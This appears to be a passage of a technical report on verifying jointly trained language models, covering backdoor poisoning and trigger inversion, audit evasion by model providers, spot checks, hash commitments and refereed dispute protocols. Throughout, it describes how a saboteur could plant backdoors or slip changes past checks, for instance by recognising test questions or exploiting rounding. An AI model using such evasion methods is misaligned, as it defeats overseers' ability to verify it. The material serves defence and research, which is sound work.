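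*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a better argument for targeted tests. Suppose a saboteur can influence training only through the labels of poisoned examples, which teach the model to misbehave on some inputs and not on others. The model has to learn the rule that separates these inputs. A defender who has the model and equally many labelled examples can then learn the rule by running the same training procedure. The saboteur therefore cannot teach a rule that is too complicated for the defender to learn, even by hiding a secret key in it.

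Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023 as inputs. In one version, a list was a trigger if the number in a secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 trigger examples, the saboteur's models followed the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. The other version's rule combined all 16 numbers in a way that is very hard to learn. Both sides did no better than guessing, even though the saboteur's models had memorised most of their training examples. The defender was also about as accurate as the saboteur on three published attacks, with triggers based on sentence structure, writing style and word patterns.

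The defender still has to obtain examples of the trigger. Kaneko tried to get them from the backdoored model with a trigger-inversion tool. The trigger was a set of strings that all had to appear in the input. With one or two strings, the tool's examples were as good as ones labelled with the true rule. With three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples. With ten, most attempts failed even when the defender had 10,000 examples.

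This result gives little protection against Bob. It does not apply to a saboteur who controls the random numbers or changes the parameters directly, and Bob can change his own parameters at any time. The defender also needs the whole model, which nobody has under shared governance.

Targeted tests are more useful alongside a process check than in place of one. If the parties verify every update and agree on the random numbers, Bob can no longer alter his parameters unnoticed. A saboteur would then have to work mainly through the training data, where a search for triggers is more likely to succeed.

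A user can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. Suppose the right answer is always three times the input, but a backdoor makes the model answer 0 when the input is 7. A user who needs the answer for 7 picks a random number from a wide range, say 105, and asks about 112 (105 + 7) and 105 instead. The model answers 336 and 315, and the difference is 21, the right answer for 7. Each question looks random on its own, so the saboteur cannot arrange for the model to answer these particular ones wrongly. The user can repeat the process with other random numbers to guard against occasional errors.

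Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that methods of this kind work when the right answers are close to a linear or polynomial function, or to one of a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. The user does not need the model's parameters. But no such function gives the right reply to a question in ordinary language, so these methods do not yet protect language models.

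### Changing the model after the test

Even a perfect test gives no assurance if Bob swaps in different layers afterwards. He might do this to add a backdoor, or to save money by running a smaller version.

Companies that sell access to language models have a similar opportunity, because customers see only the text they get back. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers several ways a provider could escape an audit, including recognising benchmark questions and treating them differently, and mixing answers from the advertised model with answers from a cheaper one.

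Someone who knows the questions in advance can also train the model on them. If a model that would normally score 70% has memorised the answers to half of the questions, it scores 85%. New questions prevent this. The parties should use each question only once, because Bob could recognise activations he has processed before, even though he never sees the text of a question.

### Hiding test questions among real ones

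A participant who cannot tell when the others are testing him has to behave well all the time to avoid being caught. *Fusion* (Dong, Weng and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea when a client sends private data to a server that runs a model.

1. The client makes B copies of each of its R real queries.
2. It adds T public examples with known answers and shuffles everything together.
3. The client and server run the model using cryptography that hides the inputs from the server.
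4. The client accepts the results only if accuracy on the known examples is high enough and all copies of each query have the same answer.

To falsify one answer without getting caught, the server has to falsify all B copies of that query and nothing else. It can only guess which inputs they are. If C(N, B) is the number of ways to choose B items from N, the server succeeds with probability

R / C(RB + T, B).

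With two queries, two copies of each and two known examples, there are six inputs and 15 possible pairs. Two of those pairs are copies of the same query, so the server succeeds with probability 2/15, or 13%. In one experiment, the client had 1,845 speech samples, made five copies of each and added 100 known examples. This reduced the probability to about 3 in 10¹⁵, well below the researchers' limit of 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. If there are at least as many known examples as copies of each query, trying to falsify several answers does not improve the server's chances.

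This guarantee covers a server that treats some inputs differently from others. But a server that used a slightly worse model for every input would give consistent answers. The client might not notice the loss of accuracy, because accuracy measured on 100 examples varied by about two percentage points in either direction. A backdoored model would also pass, because it is accurate and consistent on ordinary inputs.

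The copies and the cryptography use a lot of time and bandwidth. With ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, each query took almost nine minutes over a slow connection and required about 10 gigabytes of communication. Without the cryptography, the copies would not work in split training, because Bob would receive identical activations for every copy.

The parties could still mix in new questions with known answers and measure the accuracy. Suppose the honest model scores 80%, and Bob uses inferior layers for a tenth of all queries, lowering accuracy on those queries to 60%. Overall accuracy falls to 78%. With the error rates used earlier, the parties would need about 2,500 hidden questions to detect this drop reliably, and a new set each time they repeated the test.

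### Checking individual answers

A checker with a trusted copy of the model needs far less evidence. Language models choose each token partly at random, so two honest runs usually produce different text. *DiFR* (2025) describes a method that gives both runs the same random seed, so they should make almost the same choices. With 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish the proper model from a version with its parameters compressed to four bits each. If the provider also sends short fingerprints of the activations, two tokens are enough.

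*VeriLLM* (2025) uses recomputation to check a model that several parties run together. Each verifier recalculates its assigned segment and tests whether the original numbers differ from its own by more than rounding error would explain. This could expose a change to Bob's stage, but only if someone else has the correct version of that stage.

If Bob must keep his layers private, he could give a zero-knowledge proof for each answer. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that such proofs take hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for models on the scale of Llama 2. At 500 seconds per token, a 300-token answer would take almost two days. The paper also points out that a dishonest provider could fool some methods that compare activations by making up any text, running the agreed model over it afterwards and submitting the matching fingerprints.

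*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) cuts the proving time from minutes to milliseconds by accepting a weaker guarantee. The server commits to all the intermediate numbers behind an answer, then reveals only those along a few randomly chosen paths from the output back to the input. A single false answer may go undetected, but a server that keeps cheating is more likely to be caught with each query. If each check had a 5% chance of catching a dishonest server, 60 independent checks would have about a 95% chance of catching it at least once. The method relies on different models producing clearly different intermediate numbers. Tests confirmed this for an image classifier and a 7-billion-parameter language model, but a small change to one stage might be harder to distinguish.

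Customers who see only the text can detect some model substitutions. *API-TAIL* (2026) tests how surprising a batch of responses would be if the advertised model had produced it. On 26 honest services, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. When a provider used a different model for 10% of requests, the test detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The test is unlikely to detect a backdoored copy of the advertised model, which would produce the same text as the original until someone used the trigger.

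### Committing to the tested parameters

The parties can at least keep a reliable record of what they tested. Before the test, each party publishes a hash of its layers, a short string that would almost certainly change if even one parameter did. If Bob later hands over his layers, anyone can compute their hash and compare it with the published one to check that these are the layers that were tested.

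The hash identifies a file, but Bob can keep that file and run a different one unless he also has to provide proofs or let an auditor who has the file repeat some of his calculations.

Hashes can also fail to match when nobody has cheated. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) examines cases where developers sign a model's original parameters but users run a compressed version. Software on different machines can compress the same model slightly differently. Rebuilding one roughly four-bit version of a 1.5-billion-parameter model in another software environment changed 0.22% of the parameters, about three million, by very small amounts. A verifier who demands an exact match would reject this untampered version, but one who tolerates such differences could let a saboteur hide small changes among them. The parties can avoid the problem by compressing the model once, testing that version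 and distributing the same file to everyone.

The surest way to prevent a later switch is for all the parties to give their layers to a trusted operator, who tests the assembled model and runs that same copy from then on. Bob can no longer change his layers, but the parties give up shared governance, so this suits only a group that split the model to share the cost of training.

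## The cost of finding a fault late

Even a final test that reveals every fault may come too late to be useful. It is enough only if the parties can accept learning of a fault at the end of training, perhaps without ever finding out who caused it. Whether they can depends mainly on how often runs go wrong and how much work it would take to check every step instead.

### When starting again is cheaper

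A simple model with illustrative numbers gives a rough answer. Suppose a step-level check adds a fraction r to the cost of a run and stops every fault before it does any harm. Without the check, a fault spoils the run with probability p. The parties discover this in the final test, which costs almost nothing, and start again from the beginning. If every attempt has the same chance of failing, the expected number of wasted runs is

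p + p² + p³ + … = p / (1 − p).

The final check uses fewer resources on average if p/(1 − p) is less than r, so the two methods break even at p = r/(1 + r).

Duplicating all the work gives r = 1. In *All is Not Lost*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) measured partial duplication, in which each machine repeats the next stage's forward pass so that training can survive a crash. This lengthened each training step by 65%, from 91 to 151 seconds.

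| Step-level check | Added cost (r) | Final check is cheaper if p is below |
|---|---|---|
| A monitor such as Sentinel, if it costs 2% | 0.02 | 2% |
| Repeating the forward pass | 0.65 | 39% |
| Duplicating all the work | 1 | 50% |
| Cryptographic proofs at 1,000 times the cost | 1,000 | 99.9% |

If the step-level check stops only a share d of the faults, the final check takes less compute when p/(1 − p) is less than r/d. A step-level check that has 2% overhead and stops half of the faults therefore breaks even when p is about 4%.

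The chance p of a spoiled run grows with the number of participants. If each of 330 machines, as many as in the *Agora* run, had an independent 0.2% chance of ruining the model, p would be 48%, close to the break-even point for duplication.

The average also does not show the risk of long delays. Suppose a run takes 40 days and p is one in three. With only a final check, the parties need 60 days on average, compared with 80 if they duplicate all the work on the same machines. But the first two runs have a one-in-nine chance of both failing, in which case the parties need at least 120 days.

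### Why it matters who caused the fault

The model assumes that each new attempt has the same independent chance of success. This is reasonable for a hardware error that is unlikely to happen again. It is less reasonable for a defective chip that stays in the group, and it is wrong for a software bug like SmolLM3's, which would return whenever the developers ran the same code. An unidentified saboteur can also spoil every rerun, so the parties might never get a good model.

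Suppose ten parties each hold one stage, and one of them ruins every run. After each failure, the others expel one of the original ten at random and bring in an honest replacement. The saboteur is equally likely to be expelled first, last, or anywhere in between, so on average the group wastes 5.5 runs and expels 4.5 honest parties. If each run takes 40 days, the wasted runs take 220 days on average. If the parties could identify the saboteur after the first failure, they would waste only one run and expel no honest parties.

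The parties cannot tell from a final score which worker caused a fault, but they can collect evidence during training if several workers hold copies of each stage. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) proposes sending each training example through a randomly chosen worker at each stage and recording the route and the loss. The examples handled by a worker that sends false activations should have an unusually high average loss.

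They tried this only in a simple simulation with five stages of five workers each. Examples that passed only through honest workers had an average loss of 4.5, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and a malicious worker on the route raised both by 10%. With one malicious worker, that worker's average loss is 4.95. The four honest workers in the same stage average 4.50, because none of their examples pass through the malicious worker. Honest workers in other stages average 4.59, because a fifth of their examples do. After 500 examples, each worker has handled about 100, and chance typically moves these averages by less than 0.03, so the malicious worker is easy to find.

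Subtle tampering would take longer to trace. If the malicious worker raised the loss by only 0.01, the parties would need about 7,000 examples per worker before the difference from other workers in the same stage reached three standard errors. The method also cannot help when only one party holds each stage, because every example then takes the same route. A false gradient does not change the loss on its own example, because the last stage calculates that loss before the backward pass begins.

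Quinque and colleagues also assume that the reported losses are accurate and that workers in different stages do not cooperate. They left the method out of their system's first release.

### Testing the model during the run

The parties can also test the model during training and return to a checkpoint if it fails. Frequent tests cost more, but infrequent ones let a fault waste more work. Suppose a test costs as much as C training steps, the parties test every k steps, and faults occur at a rate of L per step. If a fault always shows at the next test, it affects k/2 steps on average. If the parties repeat only those steps, the expected extra cost per training step is

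C/k + Lk/2.

This is lowest when its derivative, −C/k² + L/2, is zero, which gives

k = √(2C/L).

For C = 10 and L = 1/50,000, the parties should test every 1,000 steps. The tests then add 1% to the computing needed for training, and repeating spoiled work adds another 1%. A test needs only the forward pass, which takes about a third of the computing in a training step, so the computing for ten training steps is enough to test on roughly 30 batches of held-out data.

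To keep the work done before the fault, the parties must locate the bad step, perhaps from stored records, and have a checkpoint from just before it. If they instead return to the last checkpoint that passed a test, they lose all k steps. The overhead is then C/k + Lk, the best interval falls to √(C/L), or about 707 steps, and the total overhead is 2.8% instead of 2%.

Both versions require far fewer extra steps than waiting until the end. At this fault rate, a run of 50,000 steps has a 63% chance of at least one fault. If any fault spoils the model and the parties test it only when training ends, they waste 1.7 runs on average, or about 86,000 steps. With regular tests, they need between 1,000 and 1,400 extra steps.

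These savings depend on the next test revealing the fault. If the fault takes another 5,000 steps to affect the loss, the extra training grows by 5,000 of the run's 50,000 steps, or ten percentage points, however often the parties test. They also need older checkpoints, because the recent ones contain the fault. Blagoev and colleagues estimate that the saved training state of a 70-billion-parameter model is about 700 gigabytes. Keeping a copy for every 1,000 steps of a 50,000-step run would take 35 terabytes, although in split training each party would store only its own share. A backdoor that never affects the loss would pass every test and remain in every later checkpoint.

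Frequent testing also causes more false alarms, just as adding benchmarks does. With 50 independent tests at a 5% false-alarm rate, an honest run has a 92% chance of failing at least one. Even a real rise in the loss may not require action. Avraham and colleagues report that the loss in the *Agora* run recovered from one disturbance within a few thousand steps without intervention. If they had gone back to a checkpoint immediately, they might have repeated work unnecessarily.

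To recognise a problem during training, the parties need to know what the loss should be at each point. For comparison, Avraham and colleagues trained the same model centrally on identical data. The central run included the effects of the compression used to send messages over the internet, so any remaining difference came from training on many unreliable machines. This is a much better baseline than a forecast from small models. But the central run covered only 27,000 of the 60,000 steps, and if its steps cost as much as those of the main run, even this partial comparison would add 45% to the total cost.

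The loss can sometimes reveal a problem without such a comparison. About 110,000 steps into the *Covenant-72B* run, Lidin and colleagues noticed that the loss and several other measures were levelling off. They reduced the size of the combined parameter changes by 35%, which helped. If they had tested only the finished model, they could not have made this correction during training.

### Scoring each contribution by its effect on the loss

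In data parallelism, the organisers can test each participant's contribution before they add it to the model. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe Gauntlet, the scoring system that the *Covenant-72B* run later used. A validator takes the model's current parameters θ, applies a participant's proposed change Δ to a copy, and calculates

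score = L(θ) − L(θ − βΔ).

Here L is the loss on a small random sample of the training data, and β sets how much of the change to apply. If the loss falls from 3.000 to 2.998, the score is 0.002. A change that raises the loss gets a negative score. The validator sets β below the training step size because one participant's change is noisier than the average of many.

The scores still varied widely from round to round, even for a participant who worked the same way throughout. The ranking within a round was more reliable, and participants who processed more data tended to rank higher. The validator therefore uses the rankings to update each participant's long-term rating, which is somewhat like a chess rating.

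In a run with a 1.2-billion-parameter model, the validators could score only five participants per round, while the system combined the changes from the 15 participants with the best overall scores. If 25 participants were active, each would have a one-in-five chance of being sampled in a given round. A participant with a good rating who began to send harmful changes would then have an 11% chance of going unscored for ten rounds.

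Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that a single very large change from one participant could disrupt training before that participant's rating falls. To limit the damage, they scale all the changes to the same size before combining them. They then use only the sign of each number in the combined change, so every parameter moves up or down by the same amount.

In the *Covenant-72B* run, an average of 24.4 participants submitted changes in each round, and the system used changes from an average of 16.9. The unused changes may still have been good, because the organisers kept more participants active than they needed so that they could quickly replace anyone who left.

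Gauntlet needs data that the validator can see. Choi, Rachuri and colleagues (2025), in *SLVR*, describe a way for participants to score one another's changes on private data, using secure multiparty computation to hide both the data and the changes. With ten malicious participants among 100, the system works as follows:

1. It assigns 21 randomly chosen participants to each proposed change.
2. For each of them, it measures how much the change raises accuracy on that participant's data, compared with the previous model.
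3. It drops the five highest and five lowest scores and averages the other 11.
4. It keeps the 90 changes with the best averages, except any that are unusually large, and combines them.

Choi and colleagues tested this on small image-recognition networks. Against attackers who knew the defence and adapted to it, the model reached 73% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. With four other defences, which check only the size or direction of each change, accuracy ended between 12% and 29%. Against simpler attacks, all the defences gave accuracies of 77% to 80%, so testing what a change does to the model helps mainly when an attacker knows how to make the change look normal.

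Keeping everything private takes a lot of time. With 20 participants, the ResNet-18 network and a simulated slow connection, one round of accuracy checks took 58 minutes on a laptop, even though each participant supplied only ten test examples. At that speed, 500 rounds of checks would take 20 days. Choi and colleagues expect that more powerful computers could do much of this work in parallel.

Scoring a contribution is harder when parties hold different layers. In data parallelism, each contribution is a change to the whole model, so a validator with a copy can test it separately. A party that holds only some layers can change only those, and a validator has to run examples through everyone else's layers too to measure the effect.

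The score can also lead a validator to blame the wrong party. In the earlier example, the loss started at 8. Bob's false gradient then made Alice lower her parameter from 1 to 0.76, while he correctly raised his own from 3 to 3.08. A validator who tried the two changes separately would find that Alice's raised the loss to 14.8 and Bob's lowered it to 7.4, so Alice would score −6.8 and Bob +0.6.

### Replacing one bad stage

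If the parties know that only Bob's stage is bad, they may be able to replace it and keep the rest of the model. Martic and colleagues studied this task, which they call model completion, because a thief who has every layer but one faces the same problem. They trained a model, reset one layer to random values, and counted how many training steps the model took to regain its earlier performance.

They also measured partial recovery. Let ℓ* be the lowest loss in the original run and L_0 the loss before training. To recover a share α of the improvement, the model has to reach

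ℓ_α = αℓ* + (1 − α)L_0.

For example, if training lowered the error rate from 100% to 40%, recovering 90% of the improvement means reaching 46%. The hardness of completing the model is the expected value of

(steps to reach ℓ_α after the reset) / (steps to reach ℓ_α in the original run)

for the fastest available method. A hardness of 0.4 means that the repair takes 40% as many steps as the original training needed to reach the same level. The measured values are upper bounds, since someone may find a faster method.

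On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, full recovery usually took about 40% of the original training steps for the eight-layer AlexNet and about 35% for the 50-layer ResNet-50. It made little difference which layer the researchers reset, but in both networks they had to train all the layers. When they trained only the new layer and froze the others, full recovery took as long as training from scratch. Partial recovery could be much faster. In ResNet-50, training only the new layers recovered 90% of the improvement in 2% to 15% of the original steps.

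The similar results for different layers may be due more to the training schedule than to the layers. Developers often reduce the size of training steps at set points in a run, and performance tends to improve quickly after each reduction. For AlexNet, the first reduction came after 60,000 batches in the original training and after 30,000 in the retraining. The hardness of recovering 90% of the improvement was 0.5 for every layer, exactly the ratio of 30,000 to 60,000. A different schedule might therefore make repairs noticeably faster or slower.

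The position of the missing layer mattered more for A3C, a program that learns to play Atari video games by trial and error. These are the average hardness values for full recovery across 44 games:

| Missing layer | Retraining all layers | Training only the new layer |
|---|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Second convolutional layer | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Third convolutional layer | 0.40 | 0.42 |
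| Fully connected layer | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Output that chooses the action | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Output that predicts the score | 0.11 | 0.26 |

The first layer was the hardest to replace, although it has less than 1% of the parameters and the fully connected layer has 93%. Martic and colleagues suggest that resetting an early layer makes the output of every later layer useless at first, so the program plays badly and has to rediscover how to get good examples to learn from. Another Atari program, Rainbow, keeps a record of past play. Replacing one of its first three layers took 38% to 51% of the original training when the researchers kept this record, and about 70% when they deleted it.

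If repairing the bad stage takes a fraction h of a run's compute and succeeds the first time, the expected waste is ph instead of p/(1 − p). With h = 0.4, waiting for the final test and then repairing takes less compute than duplication for any p, and a monitor that adds 2% to a run's compute breaks even at p = 5% instead of 2%.

Replacing a bad stage can repair the model only if the parties know which stage is bad and the other stages are sound. In Martic and colleagues' experiments, the surviving layers came from a well-trained model. If Bob sends false messages throughout training, the honest stages adapt to them, so replacing his stage might not be enough. The experiments, from 2018, also used networks much smaller than current language models, and most replaced a single layer or a small group of layers, while a stage can contain many.

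More recent results suggest that language models can recover quickly if the parties replace a stage during training. When a stage crashes, Blagoev and colleagues initialise its replacement with a weighted average of the two neighbouring stages' parameters. The neighbour with the larger recent gradients gets more weight, because it probably needs more training. Averaging worked better than copying one neighbour and much better than starting with random values, probably because neighbouring layers in a language model do similar work.

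They tested the method on a model with 500 million parameters and six stages, where each stage had a 5% chance per hour of crashing. Their training times imply that the model reached its target loss after about 14,500 steps, compared with 10,000 if no stage had been lost. If only the four middle stages could crash, there would have been about 70 crashes, each adding roughly 60 steps, or 0.6% of an uninterrupted run.

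The method worked less well when crashes were frequent. At a crash rate of 16% per hour, training took 563 hours, compared with 420 when each machine repeated the next stage's forward pass. In a larger model with 1.5 billion parameters, crashes at this rate raised perplexity after 30,000 steps from 16.1 to 17.6. The basic method also cannot replace the first or last stage, or two neighbouring stages that crash together. Sabotage would be harder to repair than a crash, because a crash shows immediately which stage is missing and leaves the others undamaged.

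Some protections against theft make repair harder. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that regularly changes the parameters on both sides of each boundary between stages so that the changes cancel out. Suppose Bob's last operation multiplies by 4 and Carol's first multiplies by 5, for a product of 20. If Bob's number becomes 8 and Carol's becomes 2.5, the product is still 20. But a thief who combines Bob's old 4 with Carol's new 2.5 gets 10. The real system does the same with large matrices.

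To see whether further training could overcome this, Long and colleagues assembled a billion-parameter language model from layers saved at different times. Training it to a perplexity of 20 took at least 60% of the computation needed from scratch. Replacing one stage might take less, because every boundary between layers was mismatched in this test. The system would still prevent honest parties from combining an old checkpoint of Bob's stage with the current versions of the others, so they would have to return every stage to the same point in training and lose all the good work done since.

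Martic and colleagues suggest that designers could choose networks that are easy to complete, to make them more robust, or hard to complete, to make them more secure. A group that relies on split layers for shared governance has to choose between the two, because anything that makes Bob's stage easier to replace would also help a thief.

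## Spot checks and audits after the run

Instead of checking every step or testing only the finished model, the parties can check a few steps at random, or keep a record of the training and examine it only if the model performs worse than they expected. Unlike a final score, both methods can show who caused a fault.

### Checking random steps

Suppose a fraction f of the training steps are bad and the parties check m steps at random. The chance that they find at least one bad step is

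1 − (1 − f)^m.

| Share of steps that are bad | 10 checks | 300 checks | 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 97% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 26% | 95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.3% | 3% |

In a run of 100,000 steps, an auditor who repeats 300 steps redoes only 0.3% of the work but will probably catch a participant who skips 1% of the steps. If only one step is bad, the auditor must repeat 95% of the run to have a 95% chance of finding it.

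A participant who knew in advance which steps the others would check could do those honestly and skip the rest. The participant therefore has to commit to the result of every step before anyone chooses which steps to check. *VeriML* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2019) describes a system of this kind for a client who pays a server to train a model.

1. The client gives the server a random seed that determines which data it must use at each step.
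2. After each step, the server computes a short identifier from the model's parameters. When training ends, it sends all the identifiers to the client.
3. Only then does the client choose a random sample of steps.
4. For each chosen step, the server recreates the parameters from the nearest checkpoint and gives a cryptographic proof that the step leads from one identifier to the next.

If the server claims 100,000 steps but performs only 70,000, ten checks detect the shortfall with more than 95% probability, and 14 checks with more than 99%. In tests on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, each proof took 12 to 17 seconds, so 14 proofs would take less than four minutes regardless of how long the training lasted.

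The server seems able to substitute a false model without changing the identifier. Each identifier is a hash of a weighted sum of the model's parameters, because proving a hash of every parameter would take too long. If the weights are 2 and 7 and the parameters are 3 and 5, the sum is 41. The server knows the weights because it calculates the sum, so it could change the parameters to 10 and 3 and still get 41. Zhao and colleagues argue that a false model would match the sum only by luck, but this does not cover a server that uses the weights to construct a matching model.

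VeriML also assumes that a server that trains honestly will deliver the resulting model. For stronger assurance, Zhao and colleagues suggest adding a final performance check, in which the server proves that the delivered model reaches the claimed accuracy on a small test set. The sampled steps would then show that the server did the work, and the test would show that the client got a good model. A server that delivered a copy with a backdoor would probably pass both checks.

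### Can penalties make up for missed steps?

A few bad steps can ruin a run. When Altenbernd and colleagues turned off gradient clipping, a single corrupted gradient permanently stopped training. Checking 300 of 100,000 steps at random would almost certainly miss a single step like that. A common reply is that the checks only have to make cheating not worth the risk.

Spot checks work well against laziness. Suppose Bob earns $1,000 for work that costs him $800, and he loses the whole payment if a check finds a step that he skipped. Skipping 1% of the steps saves him $8, but a single random check has a 1% chance of catching him, so his expected loss is $10. If he skips more, the saving and the expected loss grow in proportion, so he still loses money on average.

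Sabotage is harder to deter because the gain can come from outside the project. If tampering with one step in 100,000 is worth $50,000 to Bob, 300 checks have a 0.3% chance of catching him. He would have to put down a deposit of about $17 million for the expected penalty to match his gain. Penalties also don't prevent errors caused by faulty chips.

Penalties also require evidence of who is at fault. Zhao and colleagues consider deposits held by a smart contract, a blockchain program that makes payments automatically. If the client reports that a proof failed, the contract cannot easily determine whether the server cheated or the client is lying, a problem Zhao and colleagues leave open. To settle the dispute, the client and server need a record that a neutral third party can easily check.

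### Searching for the first bad step

In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh adapt a method for settling disputes on blockchains to the training of neural networks. The trainer keeps a record, but nobody repeats any work unless the client becomes suspicious of the model.

The record is a hash tree. The trainer hashes the model's parameters at regular checkpoints, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until only one hash, the root, is left. The root depends on every checkpoint, so a trainer who has handed it over cannot alter any checkpoint unnoticed. With 32-byte hashes, a tree for 100,000 checkpoints is about 6 megabytes.

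If the client asks for an audit, an auditor repeats the training and builds a second tree. Matching roots mean that the trainer followed the specification. If the roots differ, the auditor and trainer search for the first checkpoint on which they disagree. Suppose there are eight checkpoints and the trainer tampered between the fifth and the sixth. The hashes covering checkpoints 1 to 4 match, so the first difference is among checkpoints 5 to 8. The hashes covering 5 and 6 differ, so they compare those two checkpoints and see that 5 matches and 6 does not. Each round halves the number of candidates, so 100,000 checkpoints take about 17 rounds.

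A judge with little computing power can then repeat the training between those two checkpoints to see who is right, so the auditor cannot win by making a false accusation. A trainer who refuses to reveal a hash in time fails the audit.

These checks require two honest machines to produce exactly the same parameters. They often don't, because they add numbers in different orders and so round differently. Srivastava and colleagues have the trainer and the auditor calculate with more digits than the model needs, then round the results. This removes most differences but not all. For example, if they round to whole numbers and the trainer gets 2.4999 while the auditor gets 2.5001, the trainer rounds to 2 and the auditor rounds to 3.

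The trainer therefore logs rounding directions for the auditor to copy, but only for results close enough to the midpoint between two rounded values that the two machines could round differently. It marks the rest "ignore", because copying every direction would create new errors. For example, if the trainer gets 2.9999 and rounds up to 3, an auditor who gets 3.0001 and also rounds up would get 4.

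With this method, three different models of graphics card produced identical parameters when training ResNet-50 on small photographs and when fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as before, and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times. The GPT-2 log took about 20 megabytes per step, which would come to 2 terabytes over 100,000 steps. Almost all of it was unnecessary, because the auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 roundings per step.

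A dishonest trainer who knew the auditor's hardware could choose those roundings to its advantage. If a step had 20 of them, the trainer could pick from 2²⁰ (about a million) versions of that step. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this would not let it plant a backdoor of its choice, because each version still follows from the agreed data and settings. They also found that differences between graphics cards changed the model much less than reordering the data did. They leave a full study of deliberate rounding to future work.

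### Narrowing the dispute to one operation

Even one training step of a large model can be too much for a referee to repeat. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) continues the search inside the step until it reaches a single operation, such as one matrix multiplication. Two trainers do the whole job independently, and the referee steps in only if their results differ.

Hashing the full training state after every step would be slow. For a language model with 8 billion parameters, it takes about 15 seconds each time on an ordinary processor, or 17 days for 100,000 steps if training has to wait. The trainers therefore save only a few checkpoints at first, for example 20. When the referee finds the interval in which they first disagree, they repeat that interval and save 20 checkpoints within it, and so on. For 100,000 steps, this takes four rounds instead of 17. Each trainer repeats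 at most

1/20 + 1/20² + 1/20³ + … = 1/19,

or about 5% of the run.

Once they have narrowed the disagreement to a single step, each trainer lists the operations in its forward pass, backward pass and parameter update in an agreed order, with hashes of each operation's inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first operation on which the lists differ, obtains its inputs and repeats it. This takes roughly a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

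Arun and colleagues also avoid rounding logs. Their RepOps library makes every graphics card add numbers in the same order, so honest results match exactly and a dishonest trainer can't choose how to round. Training a language model with a billion parameters took about 60% longer this way, so two trainers would use about 3.2 times the computing of one ordinary run. That is more than plain duplication uses, but the referee can prove which trainer was wrong.

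As in refereed learning, the referee is sure to accept the right result only if at least one trainer is honest.

Gensyn already uses its method commercially to verify the judgements that AI models make in a product named Judge. Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production* names no other current use, so the practical experience so far comes from running models rather than training them.

Gensyn also proposes a version for training that needs less computing, in which one trainer does the whole job and a verifier repeats one randomly chosen interval between checkpoints. With 20 intervals, this adds 5% to the computing instead of 100%, but has only a 5% chance of finding tampering confined to one interval. Gensyn relies on penalties far larger than the rewards to keep trainers honest. At these odds, deterring a saboteur would require a penalty about 19 times the gain from getting away with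 it.

### Auditing one block of layers at a time

Srivastava's auditor and Verde's second trainer both need the whole model, which is a problem if its owners want to keep parts of it secret. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, which lets a client audit a company's fine-tuning of a model without the company having to reveal the model's parameters.

AFTUNE divides training into a grid of blocks, each covering a few consecutive layers for a few consecutive steps. The company stores the activations and gradients that pass between groups of layers, along with parameters from which it can recreate the start and end of each block. It sends the client hashes of this data. To audit a block, the client uses a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that runs an agreed program without interference from the machine's owner. The program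 repeats the block's calculations and compares the results with the record.

This arrangement would suit split training, because a stage is already a group of consecutive layers. An auditor could check Bob's stage without running Alice's or Carol's, and a failed check would point to Bob. To make this fair, Alice and Bob would both have to sign the hash of each message between them, so that neither could later claim the message had been different.

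The records take up a lot of space. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, with blocks of four layers and eight steps, training took 21% longer and produced 146 gigabytes of records for 2,048 training examples. At that rate, a million examples would produce about 71 terabytes. Checking one block took 48 seconds, and many processors can check different blocks at the same time.

The client can check a random sample of blocks, which has the same strengths and weaknesses as checking a sample of steps. Jin and colleagues calculate that if the company skips a quarter of the steps, checking 5% of the blocks catches it 87% of the time. If the company alters a tenth of the parameters in one step, the change may affect only one block, so even checking half the blocks catches it only half the time. They note that an attacker does best by corrupting as few blocks as possible.

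A client who knows which kind of tampering to look for can catch it more often by checking the blocks it affects. Replacing training examples affects the blocks that receive the data, which are only an eighth of the grid in this case. If the company replaces 10% of the examples, a client who checks a random 20% of all blocks catches it 36% of the time. With half as many checks, all on the blocks that receive data, the client catches it 98% of the time. The client should wait until training ends to run these checks, since the company could learn from early audits which blocks are safer to alter.

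AFTUNE accepts small rounding differences, so a saboteur might try to make changes small enough to pass. In the researchers' tests, an attack on the parameters needed changes orders of magnitude larger than the rounding errors in training, though a saboteur could still try to spread the change over many blocks. The gap is smaller when AFTUNE checks the finished model's answers. With 16-bit arithmetic, some harmful changes to the activations were no larger than ordinary rounding errors, so Jin and colleagues recommend at least 32 bits.

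### Checking at random during the run

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) builds random checks into the training run, mainly so that researchers can prove which data they used. A program on the trainer's machine writes a signed record of every update, with hashes of the data and the optimizer's state, and a short summary, or sketch, of the parameters before and after. After recording each update, the program draws a random number to decide whether to repeat that update. In the tests, it repeated about 1% of updates.

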